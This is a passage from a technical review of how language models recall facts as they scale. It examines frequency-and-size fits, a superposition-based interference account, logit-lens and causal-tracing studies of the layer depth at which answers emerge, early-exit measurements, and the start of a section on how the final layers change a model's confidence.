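where $P$ is the parameter count, evidently in billions, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The fit explains about 60% of the variance. That is lower than the 79% of the straight line because the curve has to predict 384 separate scores, one for each model and topic, instead of 16 averages. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 percentage points.

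Putting three sizes and three of the study's topics into the formula gives these predictions:

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Microfinance loan repayment | 1,341 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

According to the fit, a topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large for the same quality. The formula is less reliable outside the range of the data. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the school dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, but the published, rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both are roughly a hundred times the size of the largest dense model in the fit.

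The 405-billion-parameter base model recalled more obscure papers than Llama 3.1 8B did. Among correctly recalled papers, the median citation count was 806 for the larger model and 2,419 for the smaller one. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, seemed to fill in a citation format more than recall specific works. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of its 215 references, and eight of the nine works it listed in political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

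The task covers only one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. The models choose which papers to name, so the score favours whatever each one recalls most easily. The first author co-founded SourceVerify, the service used for grading, but the other four authors checked it against human ratings and found 94.4% agreement, with no fabricated reference passed as real. Lenient grading therefore probably doesn't explain the trend.

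### The signal-to-noise account

Why should more parameters bring rarer facts within reach? Smith and colleagues offer an explanation based on interference between stored facts:

1. A model meets more facts in training than it has independent directions in which to store them. It therefore stores them in overlapping directions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition.
2. Reading out fact $i$ then returns its own signal plus some of every other fact. If $v_i$ is the vector for fact $i$, the readout is
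$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$
where the angle brackets are inner products, which measure overlap.
3. Two random directions in a space of $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 1,600 dimensions that is 0.025, and with 6,400 it is 0.0125. More dimensions mean less interference.
4. A fact that occurs with frequency $f$ in training gets a signal of strength $s = f^{\beta}$. The model recalls the fact if this signal is larger than the interference, $s > 1/\sqrt{N}$.
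5. The number of usable dimensions grows with the parameter count as $N \propto P^{\gamma}$, so a larger model has a lower noise floor and rarer facts rise above it.
6. Frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the $k$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. The frequency of facts within a topic also grows with the number of works on it, as $S^{\delta}$. Counting the facts above the threshold gives the share that the model recalls:
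$$Q \propto P^{\gamma/(2\alpha\beta)} \, S^{\delta/\alpha}$$
7. A logistic function turns $\log Q$ into a quality score between 0 and 1.

Several of these steps are assumptions. The data cannot separately confirm the power laws for signal strength, usable dimensions and frequency within a topic, because only combinations of their exponents affect the fit. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function because it is convenient and bounded, rather than deriving it. Step 3 also uses the overlap between one pair of facts to stand for total interference, which would depend on how many other facts are active at once and how strong they are.

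Other steps have some support from outside the experiment. Smith and colleagues cite work on four model families in which squared overlaps between representation vectors shrink in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, as they would for random directions. They also used OpenAlex data to estimate the Zipf exponent at 1.23, close to an independent estimate of 1.24 from the behaviour of a Pythia model.

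Still, a good fit to an S-shaped curve is weak evidence for interference. Any explanation in which size and frequency both help recall, and scores stay between 0 and 1, would predict a similar curve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the data are consistent with this curve but don't rule out others.

On this account, a lower noise floor should also help facts that the smaller model already recalls, since their signal stays the same while the interference shrinks. If $\gamma = 0.40$, a rough estimate based on vector length alone, a tenfold increase in parameters would lower the floor by 37% and raise every stored fact's signal-to-noise ratio by 58%. We might then expect a large model to give "Budapest" a higher probability even if a small model already gets it right. The experiment does not test this, because it scores the accuracy of the references and records no probabilities for them.

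### Capacity and frequency

Inventing the facts makes the study of storage more controlled. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on biographies of made-up people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. One person's attributes carry about 47.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter at best, regardless of depth or width. With 100 presentations, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, and ignoring the names, 100 million parameters would hold the attributes of roughly 4 million people.

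*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the number of facts a model can memorize grows linearly with its size, in models of 30 million to 500 million parameters. The relation also held for real facts from the Wikidata database.

By this arithmetic, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. Real models of that size fail to recall many facts from Wikipedia, so capacity cannot be the only limit. One reason is that real training text repeats many facts only a few times, surrounded by other material. When Allen-Zhu and Li took seven eighths of the training tokens from biographies of people who rarely recurred, the model's capacity for the useful facts in the remaining eighth fell by a factor of 20 if each was presented 100 times.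 The loss was much smaller when the useful facts appeared more often.

Forgetting could explain this. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that knowledge of a new fact decays roughly as a power law as training continues. It proposes a learnability threshold, which is the longest interval between presentations of a fact that still lets the model build on what it learned before. If a fact appears less often than that, the model forgets it between presentations. A model may therefore fail to learn a rare fact no matter how much spare capacity it has.

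Shrinking a language model seems to damage its recall of facts before other abilities. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared smaller models with larger ones and also pruned models by removing some of their weights. In both cases, cutting model size by more than 30% significantly hurt recall of facts from training, while models cut by 60–70% largely kept their ability to use information in the prompt.

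The capacity experiments also complicate the idea that middle MLP blocks hold the facts. Models without any MLP blocks still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations, though they did worse after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that removing the last layer of a model near its storage capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, but they don't give the full experiment. A fact may therefore depend on many layers together, which makes it harder to say at what depth a model stores it.

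*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) shows that, for ordinary models, how much recall improves with size depends on how obscure the facts are. The test has 1,311 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and Li ran it on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Overall accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The gain was only about 7 points for the easiest questions, because most models already answered them correctly. It peaked at about 30 points for the fourth level, then fell to 2 for the most obscure questions. The median score on those was about 8%, and Li attributes part of it to guessing.

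Each larger model appears to recall every fact the smaller ones do, plus some rarer ones, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Li assigned questions to most levels according to which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped about 15% of candidates because a stronger reference model failed where a weaker one succeeded. The dropped questions would have shown a large model failing to recall facts that a small one can.

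### More facts or firmer facts

A rise in average recall can come from newly learned facts, or from a firmer hold on facts that the small model already knew. Only the firmer hold bears on whether larger models encode the same facts more sharply. Let $p_i^{S}$ and $p_i^{L}$ be the probabilities that the small and the large model give to the correct answer for fact $i$. The difference between their averages over $n$ facts is

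$$\bar{p}^{L} - \bar{p}^{S} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{both}} (p_i^{L} - p_i^{S}) + \sum_{i \in \text{new}} (p_i^{L} - p_i^{S}) + \sum_{i \in \text{rest}} (p_i^{L} - p_i^{S})\right]$$

where "both" contains the facts that both models answer correctly, "new" those that only the large model does, and "rest" all the others. The sum over "both" is the quantity of interest. In the following invented example it is zero.

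| Facts | Number | Average probability, small model | Average probability, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer correctly | 40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only the large model answers correctly | 30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Neither answers correctly | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All facts | 100 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Each model's own correct answers | 40 or 70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Averaged over all facts, the large model looks much more confident than the small one, even though both give the shared facts the same average probability. Averaging each model over only its own correct answers instead makes the large model look less confident, because it gives its newly learned facts lower probabilities than the shared ones. If its average probability for the shared facts rose from 0.70 to 0.78, the average over its own correct answers would be 0.70, the same as the small model's, and the comparison would miss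 the improvement.

Even when models are compared on the same facts, probabilities near 1 have little room to grow. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the odds from 9 to 99, while a larger rise in probability, from 0.50 to 0.65, increases them only from 1 to about 1.9. A comparison on well-known facts such as capitals should therefore report log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, alongside probabilities.

Studies of how recall grows mostly do not separate these effects. Li counts correct answers. The measure used by Allen-Zhu and Li includes probabilities but averages over all facts. If there are 300 possible universities, a model scores about 8.2 bits for giving the right one a probability of 1, half that for 0.058, and zero for 1/300, which is chance. A model that gives the right university a probability of 0.058 for each of two people therefore gets the same score as one that gives it a probability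 of 1 for one person and 1/300 for the other.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* comes closer because it samples eight answers to each question. The share that are correct is a rough estimate of the answer's probability. But it then counts a fact as recalled only if more than half the gradable answers are correct for each of four questions, so five correct answers out of eight count the same as eight. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that models neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall encoded facts made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from encoding more facts, and the study finds no guarantee that scaling makes encoded facts easier to recall.

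There is better evidence that frequency affects how firmly a model holds a fact. In the same study, Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones. But among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the unpopular ones. In the contradiction experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues sorted countries by how common their names are. Pythia-12B still gave the true capital in 11% of prompts for the rarest tenth of countries, about 38% in the middle and 75% for the most common tenth. Because models of this size recall at least 85% of capitals when nothing contradicts them, missing knowledge could explain the lowest figure but not the rise from the middle to the top.

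This frequency effect disappeared in some Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that training on far more text may make even rare facts robust, or that word frequency may be a poor proxy for the actual training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorized capital in less than 3% of prompts at every level of frequency, which left almost no room for an effect to show. Its base version is more informative because it gave the memorized capital in 21–32% of prompts and still showed no trend.

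Capitals also allow a rough test of whether size makes known facts firmer, because Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters already know most of them. If larger models held these facts more firmly, they might more often give the true capital a higher probability than the false one stated in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found no steady rise: the true capital was more probable in 53% of prompts at 1.4 billion parameters, 71% at 2.8 billion, 46% at 6.9 billion and 49% at 12 billion. This is weak evidence against firmer facts, because the score depends on both how strongly the model holds the memorized answer and how readily it copies from the prompt, and either could change with size.

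## At what depth the answer appears in small and large models

How strongly a model encodes a fact is a separate question from how deep in the network the answer appears. A large model could give "Budapest" a higher final probability than a small one and still need the same share of its layers to reach that answer.

The most direct test compares two models from one family. In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) traced the answers to 817 questions through the base models Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers). The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Gao used the logit lens to rank the first token of each correct answer at each layer, and recorded the first layer where that token ranked in the top 10.

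If the token is not in the top 10 at any intermediate layer, the rule sets the layer of emergence to the last layer.

The answer appeared at a mean relative depth of 97.5% in the 7B model and 95.8% in the 14B model, so size made little difference by this measure. In the smaller model, 85.9% of correct answers did not enter the top 10 before the last layer, compared with 77.7% in the larger one. Gao calls this pattern "late crystallization" and concludes that factual knowledge becomes visible abruptly at the end of the network, at the same relative depth in smaller and larger models of a family.

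### Answers that never appear

The rule gives the same score to an answer that the model retrieves in its last layer and one that it never retrieves. An answer scored as "late" may therefore be one the model does not know, and these models do not know many of the answers. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B ranked the correct option highest only 22% of the time.

*Darkness Visible* separates tokens that first reach the top rank at the last layer from tokens that never reach it. In its 12-layer model, under the tuned lens, only 3% of correct tokens first reach the top rank at the last layer, and 53% never do. Tokens that reach the top rank do so for the first time at 55% of the model's depth on average. Assigning the 53% to the last layer, as in *MechLens*, would raise that average to 79% and count 56% of tokens as late.

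The same correction is possible for Gao's models. If $q$ is the share of answers that the rule assigns to the last of $L$ layers, the mean layer of the remaining answers is

$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{early}} = \frac{\bar{\ell} - qL}{1-q}$$

This gives $(27.3 - 0.859 \times 28)/0.141 \approx 23$ for Qwen2.5-7B and $(46.0 - 0.777 \times 48)/0.223 \approx 39$ for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column of the table shows the results for all six models as relative depths. They are approximate because the published means are rounded.

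| Model | Layers | Mean relative depth, all answers | Not in the top 10 before the last layer | Mean relative depth, remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 97.5% | 85.9% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 95.8% | 77.7% | 81% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 97.7% | 89.8% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 82.3% | 27.1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 96.2% | 93.4% | 43% |

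The two Qwen models still look alike after the correction, so the claim that relative depth is stable across these two sizes still holds. The correction contradicts the claim that answers emerge only at the very end, at least for answers that appear early enough for their depth to be determined. In Pythia-6.9B, these answers appear before the halfway point on average, although they make up only about 54 of the 817.

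The choice of $k$ also affects how many answers count as late. In Qwen2.5-7B, the late share falls from 85.9% at $k = 10$ to 64.7% at $k = 100$. At $k = 1$ it is 100%, so none of the 817 correct first tokens ranked first at any intermediate layer. Gao takes the high share at $k = 100$ as a sign that the finding is robust, but a token that stays outside the top 100 at every intermediate layer may belong to an answer the model would not have given anyway.

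The first token is also a poor marker of a fact in TruthfulQA, because the reference answers are mostly short sentences that often start with a word such as "The" or "No". The rank of "The" is weak evidence of whether the model has identified the fact that comes later in the sentence. This could affect comparisons between types of question. Answers in the "Logical Falsehood" category emerged at layer 22.1 on average, while every answer in History, Psychology and Weather was recorded at layer 28. Gao interprets this as a difference between facts the model can compute and facts it must retrieve, but the categories may also differ in how their answers begin and how many of them the model has learned.

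### The control task and the checks on the lens

Gao repeated the measurement on SST-2 to test whether late emergence is specific to facts. In this task, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Only 0.5% of answers were late in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, far below their shares on TruthfulQA. The share was 49.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 100% in both Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B.

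The paper excludes Pythia and Gemma from this comparison because they cannot do the sentiment task without examples. That is reasonable, but it implies that a model can score 100% because it can't do the task. These two models also have the highest shares of late answers on the factual questions, possibly for the same reason.

Even for Qwen, the control is not a close match, because a sentiment label is one of two words, while an answer to a factual question could be almost anything. Gupta and colleagues found that models usually bring the valid options of such constrained tasks into the top ranks within the first half of their layers, well before choosing between them. A sentiment label can therefore enter the top 10 early just because it is a valid option. A smaller problem is that the paper says the factual shares in this comparison, 84.9% and 93.4%, come from 200 questions, but neither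 share corresponds to a whole number of questions.

Another check used the tuned lens on Qwen2.5-7B. It gave almost the same share of late answers, 85.7% compared with 85.9%, which Gao takes as evidence that the logit lens did not create the result. The other published figures point to a large disagreement between the lenses:

1. The mean layer of emergence fell from 27.3 to 25.1. By the formula above, the answers that appeared before the last layer did so at about layer 8 under the tuned lens, compared with layer 23 under the logit lens.
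2. The two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of questions, so at most 74.9% of answers were late under both. At least 11% of all answers were therefore late only under the logit lens, and nearly 11% only under the tuned lens.
3. That leaves at most 3.3% of answers that appeared early under both lenses, out of about 14% that did so under each one.

About the same number of answers appear early under each lens, but they are mostly different answers. Word frequency could explain the early tuned lens readings. Common words dominate that lens's output in the first layers, so an answer that starts with "The" would pass the test before the model had retrieved anything.

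A third check multiplied the output of the final normalization by a positive number $c$. This multiplies every logit by $c$ and preserves all ranks, so the layer of emergence should stay the same. It stayed the same for $c = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. But the share of late answers rose to 87.6% at $c = 1.2$ and to 95.7% at $c = 1.5$, the latter an increase of about 80 questions over the original result. Gao describes the normalization as an amplifier of late crystallization, which doesn't explain how the ranks could change. Possible causes include a constant that the code adds after the scaling, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic or a mistake in the implementation. Until someone identifies the cause, this result is better treated as a reason to be cautious about the measurement than as a property of the model.

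Removing the normalization altogether did not change the mean layer of emergence or the share of late answers, and Gao concludes that late emergence originates in the residual stream. But these measures may have been bound to stay the same. Qwen's normalization divides a vector by a single number and then applies a learned weight to each dimension. TransformerLens, the software library used in the study, merges those weights into the unembedding by default. With the weights already merged, removing the normalization removes only the division, which can't change any ranks.

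The largest shift came from post-training. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of late answers was 37.3%, compared with 85.9% in the 7B base model. Instruction tuning thus lowered the share by 49 percentage points, while doubling the size of the base model lowered it by 8. Instruction tuning probably makes the model start its reply with the kind of sentence the benchmark expects, rather than adding enough facts to explain the drop. Someone comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one could easily mistake this effect for an effect of size.

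### Facts that the model gets right

Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown answers by tracing only answers that the model got right. They apply the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts.

Answers emerged much earlier than in *MechLens*, even when the token had to rank first. Single-token answers reached the top rank at layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B (47% of the depth) and at about layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B (63%). The first token of a longer answer reached it at about layer 25 in both models. The overall pattern was similar when measured by the last layer at which a token reached a given rank instead of the first.

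Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the lens, but the choice of answers probably matters more. None of the correct answers in *MechLens* ranked first before the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which would be strange for facts that the model recalls reliably. Gao also found, on a sample of 100 questions, that later tokens emerged within half a layer of the first token on average, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that they emerged many layers earlier. If most tokens in Gao's sample were assigned the last layer by default, the average difference would be small whatever the model was doing.

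Tracing only correct answers is also more practical, because other continuations may not be attempts at the fact and may have no clear end. After "The capital of USA is", for example, a model may continue with "the best city in the world". To analyze mistakes separately, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 pick out continuations that were wrong facts and mark where each one ended. Among these wrong answers, unlike the correct ones, multi-token answers didn't need more layers than single-token ones. Small models make more mistakes, so if a study pools right and wrong answers, its average depth can change with model size just because the mix of answers changes.

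As a check, the paper measured how often a model would give the same token if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In early layers, the later tokens of an answer matched the final output much more often than the first token did, most clearly in Pythia-6.9B. The paper presents this as validation, but the check also decodes the layers with the tuned lens. It therefore confirms the pattern under a different rule but does not show whether the model has computed the answer at that depth or the lens predicts it before the model has computed it.

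The study doesn't isolate the effect of size. Its clearest contrast is between Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have the same number of layers and similar parameter counts, yet the depth at which single-token answers appear differs by about five layers. Llama3-8B also answered more of these prompts correctly (1,868 compared with 1,397), so its average may include harder facts.

### Causal tracing at different sizes

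Lens readings show the layer where an answer becomes readable, but the model may depend on the relevant information in much earlier layers. In *Evolution of LLM Stages*, Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues looked for these earlier steps in models of different sizes. The work is an informal, undated project page from the Bau Lab, a university group that studies the internals of neural networks. It gives few experimental details, so its findings are tentative.

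Causal tracing showed that models of all the sizes tested store facts at almost the same relative depth. A second experiment blocked attention from the subject tokens to the final tokens, one layer at a time, to find where the model moves the fact between them. In every size, accuracy fell when the blocked layer was at roughly 40–70% of the model's depth. That range covers about layers 6 to 11 in a 16-layer model and layers 13 to 22 in a 32-layer model, so the transfer would spread over about twice as many layers in the deeper model.

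Probes gave a different result. In larger models, a probe could read the answer from the first layers, while in smaller ones it could do so only after about the halfway point. But when the group tested whether the models were using those layers, they found that the information affected the output only 7–9 layers after the probe could read it. They suspect that probes may pick up the first traces of information before it has any causal role. This gap is a reason not to treat the layer where a probe succeeds as the layer where a model recalls a fact, so the probe results alone don't show that larger models find the answer earlier.

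Their logit lens readings also differed by size in the early layers. Smaller models tended to predict a repeat of the input token, while larger ones did not. The researchers could not tell whether the models or the lens caused this difference. The lens is a plausible cause, since it makes the same error in BLOOM and OPT-125M.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) attempted a cleaner comparison in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They ran causal tracing on six Pythia models with 6 to 36 layers, using the sentence "The space needle is in downtown Seattle". Only the largest, Pythia-12B, gave a usable result. The five smaller models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise, so there was no correct prediction to recover by restoring a clean vector.

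This failure shows that causal tracing can compare the same fact across model sizes only if the smaller model knows the fact. In Pythia-12B, an earlier group of layers mattered at the subject tokens and a later group at "downtown". Liu and colleagues compared this pattern with published results for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL, which have 28, 44 and 48 layers, and found that the groups widen roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This supports a stable relative depth, but the evidence is a comparison of heatmaps from different model families, and the Pythia results come from a single sentence.

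Liu and colleagues' main experiments suggest why the process might stretch as models get deeper. They measured the angle between the residual-stream vectors before and after each layer, over about two million tokens of web text. The middle layers of a model turn the vector by similar, small angles, which are roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers. The directions of neighbouring updates are only weakly related, so the updates don't seem to follow one smooth path. Liu and colleagues propose that many layers compute noisy, overlapping estimates of the same result, and that adding layers averages out the errors.

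If this is right for facts, a deeper model could be more confident without finding the answer at an earlier relative depth, because it would average more estimates over the same portion of the network. However, the measurements cover ordinary text, and the information a layer has added can't be determined from an angle.

### Why the tracing evidence is hard to compare

A causal tracing plot depends on how many layers the experimenter restores at once. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that experimenters often restore a window of adjacent layers instead of a single layer. With a window of three, the value at layer 10 reflects layers 9, 10 and 11. A window of ten covers 21% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers but 36% of GPT-J's 28, so it blurs the results much more in GPT-J. The important region can then seem to take up a larger share of a shallow model just because the window does.

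Results also vary between models of similar size. Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL, about a third of the way up. In a small test of eight prompts on Pythia-1.4B, which has nearly as many parameters, Gao found the strongest MLP effect at the first layer every time. The two studies used different noise levels and measures of recovery, so the models may not account for all of the difference. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), GPT-J showed a strong effect in its earliest attention layers that GPT-2 XL did not. A follow-up experiment, which stopped the restored vector from influencing later attention blocks, suggested that attention wasn't an important route for recalling the fact.

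Averages can hide how much individual facts differ. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reproduced the average separation between early MLP effects and late attention effects, but found that many individual facts don't show it. Its averages also included a weaker MLP effect at the late site. Testing a single sentence, such as the Space Needle prompt, could therefore suggest a difference between small and large models that would disappear when averaged across a thousand facts, or miss one that the average would show.

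Model size may affect which component matters most for recalling facts. Choe and colleagues found that blocking early MLP layers caused the biggest loss of factual information in LLaMA 3.1-8B, while blocking early attention caused the biggest loss in LLaMA 3.2-3B. Both components are early, so the depth is broadly similar, but a study that traced only MLP blocks could wrongly conclude that the smaller model recalls facts at a different depth. The two models also come from different releases, so the difference could be due to training rather than size.

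### Early exit

Engineers have studied a related question in work on early exit, a technique that saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once the prediction is good enough. If the answer appeared at a shallower relative depth in larger models, early exit could skip a larger share of their layers.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured this for models from several families. At each layer $\ell$ they compared the logits with those of the final layer and rescaled the similarity to a number $\tilde{S}_{\ell}$ between 0 and 1. They combined it with the share of layers that an exit would skip:

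$$A_{\ell} = \tilde{S}_{\ell}^{\,\alpha} \left(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The model's adaptability score is the average of $A_{\ell}$ over all layers except the last. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a layer at half depth with a similarity of 0.64 scores 0.57, while one at 90% of the depth with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.31.

In most cases the score rose with size within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families. Wei and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in larger models, and note that developers often distil small models from large ones, which may leave the small models with fewer spare layers. The increase is the best evidence so far that larger models approach their final output relatively earlier, but it is indirect. The score covers every token the models generated on exams, mathematics and programming tasks, and it measures agreement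 with the final output whether or not that output is correct.

The score is also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the natural way to rescale it turns a similarity of zero into 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a deep model whose intermediate logits had zero similarity to its final ones would score about 0.47, and one whose logits matched at every layer would score 0.67. The published scores run from 0.35 to 0.59. If the study used similar settings, modest differences between models are weak evidence of where an answer appears.

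In a second experiment, each model could stop at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to its final logits, which the experimenters knew in advance. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the accuracy loss within 5%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama2-7B skipped 4.7% of its layers, or about one and a half layers per token. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B skipped less than 0.2%. GPT-OSS-20B skipped the most, at 7.3%.

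These numbers are much closer to the very late emergence reported in *MechLens* than to the mid-depth emergence that Gupta and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from the rules used to decide when an answer has appeared. An answer can rank first at layer 15 while the scores of thousands of other tokens are still changing, and a rule that compares all the logits is not met until those scores settle.

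Training also affects the results. Wei and colleagues report that newer models are less suited to early exit. Their Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters fit this pattern, with the score falling from 0.52 in Llama 2 to 0.46 in Llama 3, but the Qwen scores rose from 0.36 in Qwen2-7B to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 in Qwen3-8B. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final one as pretraining went on. Post-training delayed agreement with the final output in Qwen3-4B, but in Gao's pilot it brought correct answers into the top 10 earlier. These two findings are compatible, since an instruction-tuned model may rank a good answer highly at an earlier layer and still adjust its probabilities until the last one.

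### Size compared with model family

The comparisons use such different rules that their percentages can't be averaged. The table lists what each one compared.

| Study | Models | Method and rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Logit lens, first entry into the top 10 | 97.5% and 95.8% of depth, or about 82% and 81% without the answers assigned to the last layer |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B | Tuned lens, first time at rank one, correct single-token answers | About 47% and 63% of depth |
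| Gandikota and colleagues | Several sizes | Blocking attention from the subject | 40–70% of depth in all sizes |
| Liu and colleagues | Six Pythia models, 70M to 12B | Causal tracing of one fact | Usable only in the 12B model |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 | Similarity of each layer's logits to the final ones | Earlier similarity in larger models, in most cases |
| *The Hard Decision Layer* | Granite-3.3-2B and Llama-3.1-8B | Logit lens, largest jump in the rank of the chosen option | 80% and 56% of depth |

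*The Hard Decision Layer*, in the last row, tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and reports that the larger ones decide earlier relative to their total depth. Size may not be the cause, because the models come from four different families and the 2B Granite model has more layers (40) than the 8B Llama model (32). In each model, the decision came at the same or nearly the same layer across most of the subjects tested, which the paper takes as a sign that the layer is specific to answering multiple-choice questions. That layer may therefore mark where a model selects a letter, which could be well after it recalls the fact.

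Differences between model families are often larger than the effect of size. The two Qwen2.5 models differ by about one percentage point in the corrected figures, while the 7B and 8B models from other families range from 43% to 79% under the same rule. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found a similar contrast in prompts that set a true answer against a false one. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither answer's logit changed much in the first 15 layers, and about half of each logit's final value was added in the last layer. Pythia showed activity earlier and had no comparable jump at the end. The paper suggests that the logit lens may be less reliable for the Llama model, which would make part of the contrast an artefact.

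The Qwen2.5 pair remains the most useful evidence on the effect of size alone, and it suggests that recall stretches over more layers in a deeper model rather than taking a fixed number. If recall always took 23 layers, answers in the 48-layer model would appear at layer 23 (48% of its depth), but they appear at about layer 39.

Even this comparison mixes two sets of answers. About 115 answers appeared before the last layer in the 7B model and about 182 in the 14B model. Judging by the standard deviations Gao reports, the larger model's answers were also far more spread out, by about 7 layers around their mean compared with no more than 3 in the smaller model. Suppose the 14B model found the 115 easier answers at layer 36 and another 67 harder ones at layer 44. The average would still be layer 39, or 81% of the depth, even though the shared answers had moved from 82% of the depth in the 7B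 model to 75% in the 14B model. Ruling this out would require following each answer through both models.

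## How the last layers change a model's confidence

An answer's probability can still change a lot after the answer reaches the top rank. After "The capital of Hungary is", a model might first rank "Budapest" at the top in one layer with a probability of 0.3, then give it 0.9 in the last layer. The layers in between may have brought in more information about Hungary, or they may have made the distribution more concentrated without adding any information about the answer.

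### Scaling the logits or adding evidence

Suppose "Budapest" has a logit of 4, "Vienna" 2 and "Prague" 1, and ignore all other tokens. The softmax function then gives "Budapest" 84%. Multiplying all three logits by 1.5 raises this to 94% without changing the ranking or using any knowledge of Hungary. Multiplying logits by a constant $c$ is equivalent to dividing them by a temperature $T = 1/c$, the setting that users adjust to make a model's output more or less random. Here the temperature is about 0.67. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and those above 1 flatten it.

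A layer that adds evidence changes particular logits. It can raise the logit for "Budapest" or lower the logit for a competing answer, with almost the same effect on the top answer.

| Change | Logits | Budapest | Vienna | Prague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| All logits multiplied by 1.5 | 6, 3, 1.5 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Only "Budapest" raised | 5.1, 2, 1 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
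| Only "Vienna" lowered | 4, 0.5, 1 | 93% | 3% | 5% |

The losing tokens show which kind of change took place. The log of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j$$

Scaling multiplies every difference between two tokens' logits by $c$, while evidence about one token changes only the differences that involve that token. For example, "Vienna" starts out 2.7 times as probable as "Prague". That ratio stays at 2.7 when only the logit for "Budapest" rises, but scaling increases it to 4.5. A plot of only the top token's probability doesn't show this ratio.

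The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. If a small model ends with logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a large one with 6, 3 and 1.5, the large model is more confident only because its logits are all 1.5 times as large. Both models rank the cities in the same order, with the same relative gaps. None of the studies below estimates such a scaling factor for the same facts in models of different sizes.

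### Entropy neurons

A layer can only add a vector to the residual stream, so it can't multiply the logits directly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe an indirect route through the final normalization. If we leave out learned weights and biases, the logits are

$$z = \frac{W_U\, x}{s(x)}$$

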